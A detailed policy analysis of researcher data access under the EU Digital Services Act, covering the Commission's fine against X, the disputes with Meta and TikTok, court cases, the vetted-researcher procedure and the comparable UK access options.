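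Systemic risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections, public security, public health and minors (European Commission, 2025). A study of whether a recommender system favoured one party before a German election would clearly address one of these risks, but researchers studying a US election would need to explain what their work adds to the understanding of risks in the EU.

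The Article expressly includes researchers at non-profit organisations and does not require a university affiliation. The Commission also reads it as covering researchers based outside the EU and exploratory work that may never lead to a publication. For example, a team could use public posts to decide which non-public data to request under Article 40(4).

Platforms must provide the data "without undue delay" and, where technically possible, in real time, but the DSA sets no deadline in days. Recital 98, part of the law's explanatory preamble, gives examples of the data, such as reactions, shares, comments and view counts for content from public pages, public groups and public figures. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create obligations by themselves. This limit became important when X and the Commission disagreed about scraping.

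### The Commission's case against X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the DSA. It found that X's blue checkmarks misled users, that its ad archive was inadequate, and that it had denied researchers access to public data. The data-access breach accounted for €40 million of the fine, according to *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026).

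X's duties under Article 40(12) began on 28 August 2023, a few months after it closed Twitter's free academic API. Until 9 November, it offered researchers the same paid plans as any other customer. X argued that researchers could also have requested free access through a general email address for questions about EU matters, but nobody did. When X published an application form in November, it received 151 requests in two months, so researchers probably hadn't known about the email address.

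X defended its fees by arguing that researchers commonly pay for data and can get grants to cover the cost. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) calculates that the one grant X cited would have paid for six weeks of X's $5,000-a-month "Pro" plan. The Article states that platforms "shall give" access, which the Commission takes to mean free access. The Commission adds that even if platforms may charge, the fee can't exceed the cost of providing the data, and that X charged researchers its full commercial price.

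The second answer is safer. A court might reject the Commission's reading of "shall give", because a law can require a company to supply something without requiring it to do so for free. Even then, X would have to explain why access under a legal right should cost the same as a commercial subscription.

### How X rejected applicants

By 8 May 2024, six months after the form opened, X had approved 12 applications and rejected 243, an acceptance rate of 4.7% excluding applications still under review. In 123 rejections, X told applicants that they did not appear to be using the data "solely" for research on systemic risks in the EU.

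X and the Commission disagree about what "solely" restricts. X argued that every use of the data must directly and exclusively advance the understanding of systemic risks. The Commission replied that the word restricts the purpose of the access, so researchers may not, for instance, also use the data to train a commercial AI model. A project can cover a wider subject as long as it contributes to the study of systemic risks.

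X's internal records show how strictly it applied its reading. It rejected one EU-funded project because the research concerned misinformation but did not seem to focus on "any systemic risk in the EU". It considered another only tangentially related to civic discourse. It also rejected an application from a civil-society group that wanted to track disinformation across several platforms, and its records contained no reason for the rejection.

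X later argued that such projects should have shown a link to the platform's own design, such as its algorithms. But the DSA's definition of systemic risks includes those that arise from how people use a service, and running a network of AI accounts to spread propaganda is one such use. Under X's reading, researchers who wanted to document such a network would first have to connect it to X's ranking software, and they often need the data to find out whether that connection exists.

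The narrow reading also affected successful applicants. One told the Commission that they had designed a request that would be "impossible for X to reject". X still asked them three times to confirm that they would study misinformation about elections and not misinformation in general.

X objected that the Commission had analysed only four rejections in depth and had chosen them because they looked flawed. This criticism is fair, because even with the eight further examples the Commission listed, the sample can't show what share of the 243 rejections were wrong. The more than 15 researchers and experts the Commission interviewed were not a random sample either. The Commission's case is stronger where X applied a general rule, because a rule that conflicts with the law is unlawful however many applicants it affected.

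| Subject | X's position | The Commission's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Platforms may limit access to researchers based in the EU | The research must concern EU risks, but the researcher can be anywhere |
| Affiliation | The reference to non-profit bodies excludes people who belong to none | Only access to non-public data requires an affiliation |
| Funding | Questions about board members, shareholders and indirect funding help to establish independence | Applicants have to disclose only the funding of the research |
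| Missing rules | The right could not work until the Commission adopted detailed rules | The Article applies directly, and the power to adopt those rules covers other parts of Article 40 |

Two researchers told the Commission they suspected that X was using the form's funding questions to identify who funds research on platforms. They had some cause for concern because X had recently sued several of its critics, but the decision cites no evidence that X used the answers that way.

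X also argued that caution protected its users, because someone might pose as a researcher and pass data to a competitor or a hostile government. An academic did pass Facebook data to Cambridge Analytica. But X was selling the same data, in the same detail, to anyone who paid for its API, and its standard rejection email invited applicants to consider the paid plans. A hostile government could afford $5,000 a month more easily than most academics, so turning researchers away did little to protect anyone. Few of X's rejections mentioned privacy or security.

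### Delays and short access periods

X approved no applicants until 26 January 2024, almost five months after its duties began. Three employees handled the applications alongside other work. X claimed that it had replied promptly to 96.4% of applicants, which may be true, but its first email was often just a notice that the application was under review. One applicant answered several rounds of questions over four months before X rejected him because his university was outside the EU, which X had known from the start.

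X defended its standard six-month access and monthly quota of a million posts by noting that one applicant had asked for only 250,000 posts a month and that some applicants needed six months or less. It also said it had extended access for all four researchers who requested more time, but the extensions came after the Commission issued its preliminary findings in July 2024. The standard terms were therefore adequate for some studies, but researchers with longer projects had to begin without knowing whether they could finish, because X told them about the limits only after approving their applications.

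### Scraping without prior permission

The Commission required X to open its API and also found that X broke the law by forbidding qualified researchers to scrape public data. Under Recital 98, platforms "should not prevent" such researchers from using this data, and the Commission treats a contractual ban as a way of preventing them.

The Commission also had practical reasons. X's API can't show how the recommender system changes a user's timeline in response to what that user does, so researchers have to observe the timeline directly. They also need an independent sample to check whether the API returns everything it should. One researcher told the Commission that ethics boards are unlikely to approve projects that violate a platform's terms, so a ban can stop a study even if the company never enforces it.

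X gave three main replies:

- Its terms did not ban scraping completely, because researchers could ask for written permission, and none had done so.
- Unrestricted scraping would strain its servers, encourage fake accounts and reduce API sales, and forcing X to accept it would violate its property rights and its freedom to conduct a business.
- The Article creates a right to controlled access, not a right to scrape. Recital 98 refers to aggregated data and tells platforms to anonymise or pseudonymise personal data where the research allows, but scrapers collect posts in their raw form.

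The Commission rejected the first argument, reasoning that making qualified researchers wait for permission is itself an undue delay. Disinformation and posts from fake accounts often disappear within weeks, so a researcher who waits two months for an answer may find little left to collect. Between August and November 2023, X had no effective process for granting permission.

X's second argument applies mostly to a policy of letting anyone scrape, but the Commission asked X to admit only researchers who meet the Article's conditions. A slow scraper run by a university puts little strain on servers, and X loses no API sales because qualified researchers are entitled to free data anyway. It is harder for X to tell these researchers from impostors, since people can start scraping without applying first.

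The third argument is X's best. "Give access to data" most naturally means handing data over, and the instruction not to prevent the data's use appears only in a recital. X also cited *Ryanair v PR Aviation*, a 2015 case in which the EU's highest court held that a website owner could restrict scraping by contract when neither copyright nor database rights protected the data. That case predates the DSA and did not involve a legal right to research. Still, the scraping finding seems more vulnerable on appeal than the findings about fees or location. The Commission's best response is that official tools need independent checks, such as Bekavac and Mayer's audit of Meta and TikTok.

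### X's plan to comply

X had to submit a plan by mid-April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. The Commission accepted it in mid-July. X promised to screen applications faster and more accurately, provide data for free, and change its terms to no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data. X has until mid-January 2027 to do this and must then submit an independent audit.

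The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, considered X's proposed changes only partially adequate. In its opinion of 15 June, it judged the audit measures insufficient and therefore found the whole plan insufficient. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Commission then clarified several points that X must take into account.

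The Board had good reason to focus on the audit, because an auditor could confirm that X has an application form, a fee waiver and revised terms without checking whether the API returns the posts users see. Bekavac and Palmieri want the auditor to check this. They also note that X changed auditors after receiving the only critical report in the first round of DSA audits.

X's plan has two other gaps. X promised "appropriate volumes of data" without stating a number, and it promised only to remove a contractual ban, so it could still use bot detection to block a qualified researcher's scraper or suspend the account that runs it. The plan may also leave researchers unsure whether they are eligible. If a researcher scrapes two million posts in a day believing they qualify, and X disagrees, they could face a claim for €30,000 in liquidated damages.

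It was unclear by the autumn whether X had kept its promise on scraping. Its summary of the October 2026 terms mentioned no exception for researchers, though X still has time to add one before the deadline.

### The appeals and the US intervention

X is carrying out the plan while challenging the decision behind it, because an appeal to the EU courts doesn't automatically suspend a Commission decision. Brandstätter and Crofts (2026), in *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court*, report that the General Court in Luxembourg registered three cases on 16 February 2026, brought by X Internet Unlimited Company and X Holdings (T-114/26), X.AI Holdings (T-120/26) and Elon Musk (T-121/26).

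EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises X.AI Holdings' eight arguments. In the seventh, which directly concerns researchers, the company accuses the Commission of inventing obligations about the scope and manner of access that Article 40(12) does not contain. If the court agrees, platforms could again charge fees or ban scraping, depending on which obligations the court rejects. Several other arguments concern who can be liable. The Commission had treated Musk and his companies as a single economic unit and held them jointly responsible for the fine. X.AI Holdings also complains that the fine covers a period before the company existed.

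The United States applied on 24 September 2026 to intervene in the cases brought by X Internet, X Holdings and Musk. In the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the government argues that the Commission exceeded its territorial jurisdiction by reaching American companies that do not operate in the EU. It also invokes the corporate veil, the principle that a company's owners are not generally liable for what the company does. It says the Commission extended its scrutiny to Musk as a private individual and to his companies that are unrelated to X.

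These arguments are stronger for Musk and his American companies than for X Internet Unlimited Company, the Irish company through which X operates in the EU. A foreign owner's liability is a real legal question, but an Irish company that serves EU users can hardly claim to be outside the EU's jurisdiction. If the court removed only the American parties from the decision, X would still have to give researchers data. But the fine might fall, because the Commission considered the wider group's turnover when setting it.

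To intervene, the United States must show that it has an interest in the result. The court does not appear to have ruled on the application by early December 2026. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens and that the Commission was ready to defend its position in court (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

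### Preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok

In October 2025 the Commission reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had also breached Article 40(12). It suspected that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok made researchers follow burdensome procedures and often left them with partial or unreliable data. Preliminary findings are formal accusations that a company can answer before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

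These cases differ from X's because Meta and TikTok run working research tools and admit many more researchers. The main question is whether the data is good enough. The audits by Bekavac and Mayer and by Entrena-Serrano and colleagues suggest that it often isn't, at least for studies that start from what users saw. A finding against either company could therefore establish how complete a research tool has to be.

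Meta disagreed that it had broken the law and said it had improved its tools since the DSA took effect. TikTok argued that loosening its safeguards would put the DSA in conflict with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and asked regulators to explain how to comply with both. The Commission can't answer TikTok quite as it answered X, because X was selling the data it withheld. Bekavac and Palmieri argue more broadly that an industry of monitoring firms sells companies the social-media data that researchers can't get. But if those firms obtain data without a platform's consent, their sales don't prove that the platform considers it safe to share.

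Within weeks of the findings, Meta lowered the Content Library's follower threshold for Instagram and handed the review of applications to an outside body. The timing suggests that the investigation had some influence, although Meta had lowered the threshold twice before.

On 5 December 2025, the day it fined X, the Commission settled a separate case with TikTok by accepting binding commitments to improve the platform's advertisement archive. The investigation into TikTok's data access continued, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, which covers the period to February 2026. The Commission fined X almost 17 months after issuing preliminary findings against it. At the same pace, decisions on Meta and TikTok would arrive in spring 2027, three years after the Commission opened the investigations.

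### Democracy Reporting International's lawsuits in Berlin

Some researchers have gone to court themselves because they can't wait three years to study an election. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a non-profit in Berlin that studies elections and online debate, sued X before Germany's federal election of 23 February 2025. On 6 February the Berlin regional court issued an interim order requiring X to give DRI access to its public data until shortly after the vote.

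X challenged the order. In May the court ruled against DRI because it did not consider the matter urgent enough for interim proceedings. But it accepted that a researcher could bring this kind of claim in Germany, so DRI would not have to sue X in Ireland, where the company has its EU base.

DRI tried again before Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026, and this time won on appeal. In February 2026 Berlin's higher regional court ordered X to give it public data about the election. The case showed that a German organisation could use a German court to obtain data from an Irish company about an election in another member state. The ruling binds only X and DRI, but researchers elsewhere in the EU can cite it to argue that Article 40(12) gives them a right they can enforce in court.

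Lawsuits like these work only if the court rules quickly. If a platform contests an order until after election day, researchers miss the real-time data even if the platform loses, and users may have deleted posts by then. Suing also requires money or free legal help, which DRI got from the Society for Civil Rights, a German organisation that brings public-interest cases. Researchers may also fear retaliation. Pierri and colleagues report that some platforms hinted at legal action against researchers and non-profits in meetings with them.

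### Reddit's designation

The Commission designated Reddit in August 2026. The DSA's strictest rules apply four months after a platform receives notice of its designation, so Reddit's duties under Article 40(12) begin in December 2026, about three months before it plans to close public access to its API.

Reddit can close its general API, since the Article does not require platforms to keep one open, but Reddit must then give qualified researchers another way to get public data. Reddit for Researchers, as Data365 describes it, may be too narrow, because it is for academic projects and the Article also covers researchers at non-profits outside universities. Under the Commission's decision on X, Reddit also cannot charge qualified researchers commercial prices once the programme's free period ends.

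Reddit's terms require written consent for scraping, much as X's did. Under the Commission's reasoning, Reddit would have to exempt qualified researchers from that rule. But the decision is addressed only to X and its owners, so the Commission would have to open a new case to apply the same reasoning to Reddit.

### The missing definition of "publicly accessible"

The DSA does not define "publicly accessible". According to Verfassungsblog (2025), lawmakers added Article 40(12) late in the process and settled its wording in closed negotiations. Verfassungsblog argues that, under the term's ordinary meaning, researchers should be able to get whatever a platform itself displays to the public. This reading is a sensible starting point, but it leaves several disputes open.

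The most urgent question is whether posts behind a login wall count as publicly accessible, given Reddit's plans. A post that anyone can read after opening a free account is public in the everyday sense, and the Commission applied the Article to X, which shows little to logged-out visitors. If a login page made posts private, a platform could avoid its duty by adding one. Private messages and closed groups are different, because their members choose who may read them.

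Follower thresholds are harder to defend. Instagram can recommend a post from an account with 50 followers to thousands of strangers, but Meta excludes most personal accounts of that size from its Library. The Article itself contains no minimum audience, and recital 98, which Meta could cite, mentions "public figures" only in a list of examples. Meta has a legitimate concern about people who don't expect researchers to collect their posts. It could address this by removing names, which the recital recommends where the research allows it.

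Platforms also send data to a user's browser without displaying it. Under the ordinary meaning that Verfassungsblog describes, this hidden data would probably fall outside the right. Bekavac and Palmieri want the definition of publicly accessible data to include everything a platform recommends to users and all the accompanying metadata. The law gives their position some support, because the DSA defines an "online interface" as software, not just what appears on a screen.

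Both definitions of publicly accessible data cover the label Instagram displays when it identifies a post as AI-generated, so Meta should include that label in its research tools. Only the broader definition covers a hidden field that records how Meta detected the AI content. Under the narrower definition, researchers could measure how people react to labelled posts, but not how often Meta's systems detect AI content and leave it unlabelled.

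Neither definition covers data on what individual users are shown. A post in someone's feed may be public, but its appearance in that feed is not. The same problem affects ChatGPT, which the Commission has also designated, because ordinarily only the person who asks a question sees the answer.

The Article is just as vague about timing. Meta can take up to four days to add newly eligible accounts to its Library, although users see those accounts' posts immediately. Meta would have to show that faster access is technically impossible or that the delay is justified for another reason. The law also doesn't specify whether researchers may keep a public post if its author deletes it after they collect it.

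*Access Granted*, by Democracy Reporting International (DRI), calls on the Commission to settle such questions in official guidance, an idea that TikTok also supported early on. DRI argues that the DSA has in many cases made access worse by prompting platforms to adopt more restrictive rules. That doesn't explain why X ended free access, which it announced months before its duties began. Guidance would still help researchers who now have to satisfy different rules at each company, but it would not bind the courts. The General Court could give an authoritative interpretation in the X cases, but those mainly concern who got access and on what terms, so the judges may be able to decide them without defining which data is public.

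## The EU procedure for non-public data

Article 40(4) of the DSA covers data not included in the right to access public posts, such as records of which posts a platform showed to which users. A national regulator, rather than the company, decides who gets this data. The procedure could not start until the Commission had written detailed rules. It published them in July 2025 as a delegated act, a regulation that fills in the technical parts of an existing law (European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025)). The rules took effect on 29 October 2025.

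Researchers had good reason to want a regulator to decide. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, surveyed 116 researchers in spring 2025 for its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). Of the 27 who had used a platform's own access programme, two received all the data they requested, 16 part of it and nine none.

### What researchers can request

The preamble to the delegated act, European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), gives examples of the data:

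- users' profiles and networks of relationships;
- individual records of what users saw and how they reacted;
- data used to personalise recommendations;
- data on how advertisers target people and what they pay;
- results of A/B tests, in which a company tries a new feature on some users and compares them with the rest;
- data on content moderation, including logs of changes to the systems and archives of moderated posts.

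Researchers can also request other data. Data from A/B tests may be the most valuable, because it can show what a change to the ranking caused, and outsiders can rarely run such experiments on a real platform.

Suppose a team at a German university wants to know how often TikTok's recommender system showed AI-labelled political videos in the four weeks before a national election. The simplest dataset would list how many times the feed showed each labelled video each day, plus the daily total for all political videos. It would raise few privacy problems because it would contain nothing about individual viewers, but it couldn't show whether a small group of people saw most of the videos. For that, the team would need viewing histories from a random sample of users, with codes in place of names. EU privacy law still treats coded histories as personal data.

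Another difficulty is that a count of labelled videos misses any AI-generated video that nobody labelled. The team could also ask for the results of TikTok's internal AI detection, if TikTok keeps them, but that request is more sensitive because a propagandist could use the results to learn which videos escape detection.

### The data catalogue and the application

The team would start with TikTok's data catalogue. Every designated platform must publish one, describing the data it holds and suggesting how researchers could access it. The team could also request data that isn't listed, but the catalogue should help them describe a dataset they have never seen. In September 2026, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social-science institute, said the catalogues were still underdeveloped and highly superficial (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search*, a live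 report of her talk).

Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by treating data as predefined sets of aggregated, anonymised numbers. TikTok could use that definition to refuse to supply viewing histories, or its written instructions for deciding which videos are political. Its argument would be weak for viewing histories, because the delegated act explicitly mentions individual-level exposure. It is less clear whether the instructions count as data.

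The team then applies through the Commission's online portal, submitting a separate application for each platform. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025) lists seven conditions. Five largely match those for public data under Article 40(12), except that the research may also assess the measures platforms take against systemic risks. The other two, which don't apply to public data, require applicants to belong to a research organisation and commit to publishing their results free of charge.

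A team requesting viewing histories must also state the legal basis for processing personal data and show that it has assessed the privacy risks. If it wants the videos themselves, it must explain why TikTok's Research API isn't good enough. The delegated act allows evidence that another source is unreliable, so the team could cite the audit in which Entrena-Serrano and colleagues found public videos missing from the API.

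### The local and the deciding regulator

The team can apply to the German Digital Services Coordinator (the DSA's term for a national regulator), the Bundesnetzagentur, or directly to the Irish one, Coimisiún na Meán, which makes the decision because TikTok's EU base is in Ireland. The Irish regulator encourages researchers to apply in their own country first. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Stronger enforcement of the Digital Services Act through data access* (2025), the German regulator would consult the data protection authorities and forward the application to Ireland with an initial assessment. The assessment is not binding, and applicants can challenge only the final decision.

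Ireland must decide within 80 working days (about 16 weeks) of the team's application. It either sends TikTok a reasoned request (the formal demand for the data) or tells the team why it won't. It can take longer if it explains the delay and sets a new date.

A similar application has already failed. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, from two Dutch universities, applied on the day the portal opened. They wanted TikTok data to study paid political content, including hidden influencer marketing, around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two team members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. In February 2026 the Irish regulator found that the team had failed five of the seven conditions.

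Coimisiún na Meán wanted more information on the researchers' affiliation, although they worked full time at their universities. They had submitted documents in a language other than English or Irish, the only two the regulator accepts. It also wanted more on their commercial independence, their security arrangements, why they needed data for the periods requested, and how they would publish results without exposing personal data.

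Four of the five objections would have blocked the application even if the regulator had accepted the employment document, whose rejection over its language seems harsh because a translation would have fixed it. Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for preparing the application to the standard of a research grant, when the regulator needed evidence for a decision that someone could challenge in court. They advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They also applied before much of the official guidance existed, so the German team would have a better idea of what to submit.

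### TikTok's grounds for objecting

If Ireland's regulator approves the application, it sends TikTok a reasoned request that sets when access must begin and end and how TikTok must provide it. The regulator publishes an overview of the request on the portal, so later applicants can see what succeeded. The DSA gives TikTok 15 days to ask for changes, and only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that supplying the data would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. TikTok must also propose an alternative, and the regulator has another 15 days to decide.

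The first ground could prevent an election study. The delegated act doesn't require a platform to preserve data while an application is pending, so TikTok may have deleted the viewing records before the Irish regulator asks for them. The team would be wise to apply before the election, even though it can't analyse the final weeks until afterwards.

The strength of the second ground depends on the data. Daily counts of how often the feed showed a video reveal little about how the ranking works, but spammers could use the weights TikTok gives its ranking signals to promote their videos, and competitors could copy them. The regulator must consider how likely and how severe the harm is, and whether the conditions of access would prevent it. Under European Commission rules, commercial considerations are not an automatic reason to refuse access, though they can justify stricter conditions, such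 as a confidentiality agreement or a closed computing environment.

This is a reasonable compromise, but a broad confidentiality agreement could stop the team from publishing its main finding. If the data showed that one ranking signal strongly favoured AI-generated videos, TikTok might call that signal a trade secret. The Princeton group turned down Facebook's advertising dataset in 2021 over a similar worry. Under the EU procedure, the regulator sets the conditions, so the team can ask the regulator as well as TikTok about them before signing.

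### Mediation and the time limits

If TikTok disagrees with the regulator's decision on its objections, it can ask for mediation, which the regulator may decline. TikTok pays for the mediator, and the regulator can invite the researchers to join. If mediation fails, the regulator's decision stands.

| Step | Time limit | Weeks since the application |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland sends a reasoned request or refuses | 80 working days | 16 |
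| TikTok asks for changes | 15 days | 18 |
| Ireland decides on the changes | 15 days | 20 |
| TikTok asks for mediation | 5 working days | 21 |
| The two sides appoint a mediator and begin | 20 working days | 25 |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days | 33 |

If TikTok used every step, the dispute would end nearly eight months after the application, not counting public holidays or extensions. The team might then have to wait for TikTok to prepare the data.

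Either side can also go to court at any point. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide for companies, says that a platform that believes the researcher is not entitled to any data may need to challenge the reasoned request itself under Irish law. Such a case could easily outlast the mediation timetable, and the delegated act sets no deadline for a court.

### Secure access and the rules on using the data

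The Irish regulator chooses how the team receives the data. It might let TikTok send the daily counts as an encrypted file. For viewing histories, it could require a secure processing environment, a closed system like the ones for the Meta Content Library. The operator, either TikTok or a third party, must give each researcher a separate login, record who accesses what, and provide enough computing power for the project.

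In some respects these terms are better than those of the official research tools. TikTok can't impose deletion rules like those of its Research API, or restrict standard analysis software, unless the reasoned request includes those limits. It must also supply documentation, such as a codebook explaining each field. According to the preamble, researchers should also be able to combine the data with other sources, which Meta's environment has largely prevented. The German team could therefore ask to link consenting users' viewing histories to their survey responses and find out whether those who saw more AI-labelled videos changed their views.

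Checking the results would be harder. According to Coimisiún na Meán, vetted researchers may not share the data with anyone outside the application, including a journal's peer reviewers. Another team that doubted the findings would have to apply for the same data and wait months. Adding a colleague to the project or using the data for a second project also requires a new application. The ban on sharing makes sense for viewing histories, but it is hard to justify for daily totals that identify nobody. The regulator could reduce the problem by approving a second university at the outset to repeat the analysis.

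### Applications and outcomes by September 2026

On 19 May 2026 the Commission and several national regulators met the platforms to prepare for the first requests. Regulators had received 49 applications by then, mainly for social-media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Common subjects included illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. A Commission official said no researcher had yet obtained data, but regulators were getting closer to granting access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026).

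| Where researchers applied | Date of figures | Applications | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | June 2026 | 9 | 6 withdrawn, 1 refused by Ireland, 2 pending in Ireland |
| Netherlands | February 2026 | At least 1 | Refused by Ireland |
| Whole EU | May 2026 | 49 | No data delivered |

The German figures combine the Bundesnetzagentur's minutes of a January meeting (*Öffentliches Protokoll über die 7. Sitzung des Beirates*, 2026) with its June report (*Bericht des Digital Services Coordinator*, 2026). The six applicants withdrew because they could seek the data through the simpler route for public posts. That may have saved them months, but the German regulator said in January that it had no feedback on whether that route had met their needs.

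In the talk that Bruns reported, Weller said nobody in the EU had won approval by 16 September. By then the ordinary 80-day limit had expired for all 49 applications counted in May, so each must have been withdrawn, refused, sent back for more work or left undecided past the limit. Weller said regulators were asking applicants several rounds of questions before even considering approval.

A platform receives a reasoned request only after an application is approved, so TikTok and the other platforms had not yet had a chance to object to one. Trade secrets and mediation may cause long delays later, but they don't explain the first year's results. The platforms have contributed to the problem by publishing poor catalogues, which make it harder to write a precise application.

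### Ireland's caseload

Ireland decides on applications for 15 of the 25 platforms that the Commission had designated by September 2025, when Coimisiún na Meán published its survey of researchers. The 15 include the seven that respondents most wanted to study. In the survey, 103 researchers expected to submit 602 applications within a year, including 448 in the first six months. Of those 448, 317 were for platforms based in Ireland.

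In practice, regulators across the EU received 49 applications in almost seven months. Ireland's queue has therefore been much shorter than the survey suggested, and can hardly be the main reason for the lack of approvals. Each application still takes a lot of work, because officials must assess its security plans, compliance with privacy law and research design together. The Irish regulator was still recruiting for this work in January 2026 (Coimisiún na Meán (2025)), only weeks before its first decisions were due. If approvals begin and researchers see that the procedure works, they could submit many of their postponed applications at the same time.

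The survey was a poor forecast partly because the regulator asked researchers to pass the questionnaire on to colleagues, so people already interested in platform data were more likely to answer, and 28% of respondents were in Ireland. They also answered before the final rules existed. Their answers are more useful as a guide to the obstacles they expected.

| Expected obstacle | Share of respondents |
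|---|---|
| Secure and stable funding | 58% |
| The application process | 47% |
| Meeting compliance requirements | 45% |
| Legal, personal or safety repercussions of studying platforms | 43% |
| Lack of infrastructure and legal resources at their organisation | 33% |

### Funding and secure facilities

Only 16% of respondents had full funding for their planned applications, and 21% had none. For another 20%, funding was still being negotiated or depended on getting the data. A funder may hesitate to pay for a project that might never receive its data, while a regulator wants proof of security arrangements that the team can't afford without a grant. The delegated act helps a little by letting researchers apply while a funder is still considering their proposal, but it doesn't create a fund for them. It requires platforms to pay for mediation but doesn't settle who pays for a secure environment.

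Just 39% of respondents had access to such an environment. SOMAR charges a new team about $5,500 for the first year, which gives a rough idea of the fee for using an existing environment. That fee doesn't cover the time of lawyers and security staff, and building an environment would cost far more. Teams spread across several universities, as the Dutch applicants were, also need contracts that settle who is liable if data leaks.

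Many researchers probably underestimated these demands. In the survey, 53% expected to request individual-level data with names replaced by codes, and 34% data that directly identified people. Yet only a third expected to use a secure environment run by a platform, and a third one run by someone else. Most hoped for an API or a transfer to their own servers, which regulators are less likely to allow for sensitive data. A shared European facility would spare each university from building its own, and regulators would have to assess its security only once.

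### Researchers without an affiliation

Anyone may apply, but only people affiliated with a research organisation can succeed. Coimisiún na Meán says such organisations may include civil-society groups that conduct scientific research to support a public-interest mission. Independent researchers don't qualify, and neither do most journalists, because a newsroom is not ordinarily a research organisation. They can still request public posts under Article 40(12), but those posts can't be used to determine what TikTok showed people, which was the German team's question.

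There are sound reasons to prefer affiliated applicants, since an institution can provide secure computers, take legal responsibility and discipline someone who misuses the data. But affiliation is a weak guarantee of honesty, as the Cambridge Analytica affair showed. A secure environment limits what a reporter can copy as much as what a professor can, so the EU could let journalists use less sensitive datasets in one. Until then, a newspaper can work with a university team, but its reporters can't examine the data themselves and must rely on the team's published results.

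## Access rules in the United Kingdom and the United States

Researchers anywhere can use the DSA's right to public data, but only to study risks in the EU. A team studying a British or American election has to rely on national law, and neither country yet gives researchers a right to platform data. UK ministers have the power to create such a right. In the US, a bill to create one is before Congress but has not passed.

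### The UK power to create researcher access

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added a section on research to the Online Safety Act 2023, which makes online services legally responsible for protecting their users. Since August 2025 the government has been able to make regulations requiring companies to provide information for independent research into "online safety matters". It doesn't have to make them, and researchers get no information under the new section until it does.

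The Act leaves most of the scheme's design to regulations. These can provide for an application procedure, fees for researchers or companies, and fines for companies that refuse to supply data. Ofcom could run the scheme, or the government could create a new body to do so. The regulations can't require companies to break data protection law or hand over legally privileged material. The government must consult Ofcom, the privacy regulator, and representatives of companies and researchers, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the first set of regulations.

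The UK scheme could be open to more people than the EU's procedure for non-public data. Under the Act, any research not done on behalf of a regulated company counts as independent, so the regulations could admit journalists.

But the UK scheme may cover fewer subjects than the DSA, which covers elections and civic discourse. The UK scheme covers "online safety matters", which are those that Ofcom deals with as online safety regulator. A study of AI accounts run by a foreign state would probably qualify, because foreign interference is one of the offences that UK law requires platforms to tackle. Researchers studying whether a recommender system favoured one lawful party over another would have a weaker claim.

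### Ofcom's options and the Taskforce's plan

Ofcom's 2025 report to the government, which was meant to inform any future scheme, set out three options without choosing one.

| Option | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify existing law | Authorities explain what the law allows on scraping and data donation | Researchers must still collect the data themselves and would get little non-public data |
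| Create new duties | Companies approve researchers and supply data, and a regulator enforces the rules | Researchers have no say in which data companies offer |
| Set up an intermediary | An independent body vets researchers and arranges access | It would be costly, and no existing body clearly has the skills |

The second option resembles the EU's right to public data, and it has the same flaw of letting companies decide who may study them.

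An intermediary could vet researchers for access to a standard set of data, negotiate with companies over the specific datasets each researcher requests, or run a repository itself. Negotiating over specific datasets is closest to the EU procedure for non-public data, and it could give researchers exposure data, which a standard set might leave out.

Ofcom concluded that no single access model would meet every need and that the government could combine models. In September 2026 the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce, set up by the research programme Smart Data Research UK, reached a similar conclusion and proposed a sequence of measures. Its report's lead author, Boutopoulou, says regulators could soon publish clearer guidance on public-interest scraping and standardise data donation. A legal safe harbour for researchers who scrape data would follow in the medium term. An intermediary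 created by law would take longest, because the government must first decide how to fund, design and govern it.

This order is practical because guidance needs no new legislation and a formal application procedure can start slowly, as the EU's did in its first year. However, of the three routes, only the intermediary could supply exposure data for a whole platform, so researchers would wait longest for the data they most need.

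The UK government appears to have made no regulations on researcher access by early December 2026. According to Project DISCO's *Researcher access under the Online Safety Act*, an undated post on a technology-industry blog, officials were expected to consult on proposals "later this year".

### The High Court ruling on Ofcom's data demands

Ofcom already has the power to demand data for its own work. In February 2026 it sent notices to Meta, TikTok and X, asking how many posts they had removed or made less visible and how many users had seen harmful content. All three companies went to court.

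*Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the companies' objections to Ofcom's notice. X called it the most burdensome it had received from any regulator. Meta said Ofcom wanted detailed information about seven Meta services without clearly defining why. TikTok said Ofcom had bypassed a separate monitoring system that has its own safeguards. Ofcom replied that it needed the figures to judge whether the new rules were working, and that it had already narrowed its request.

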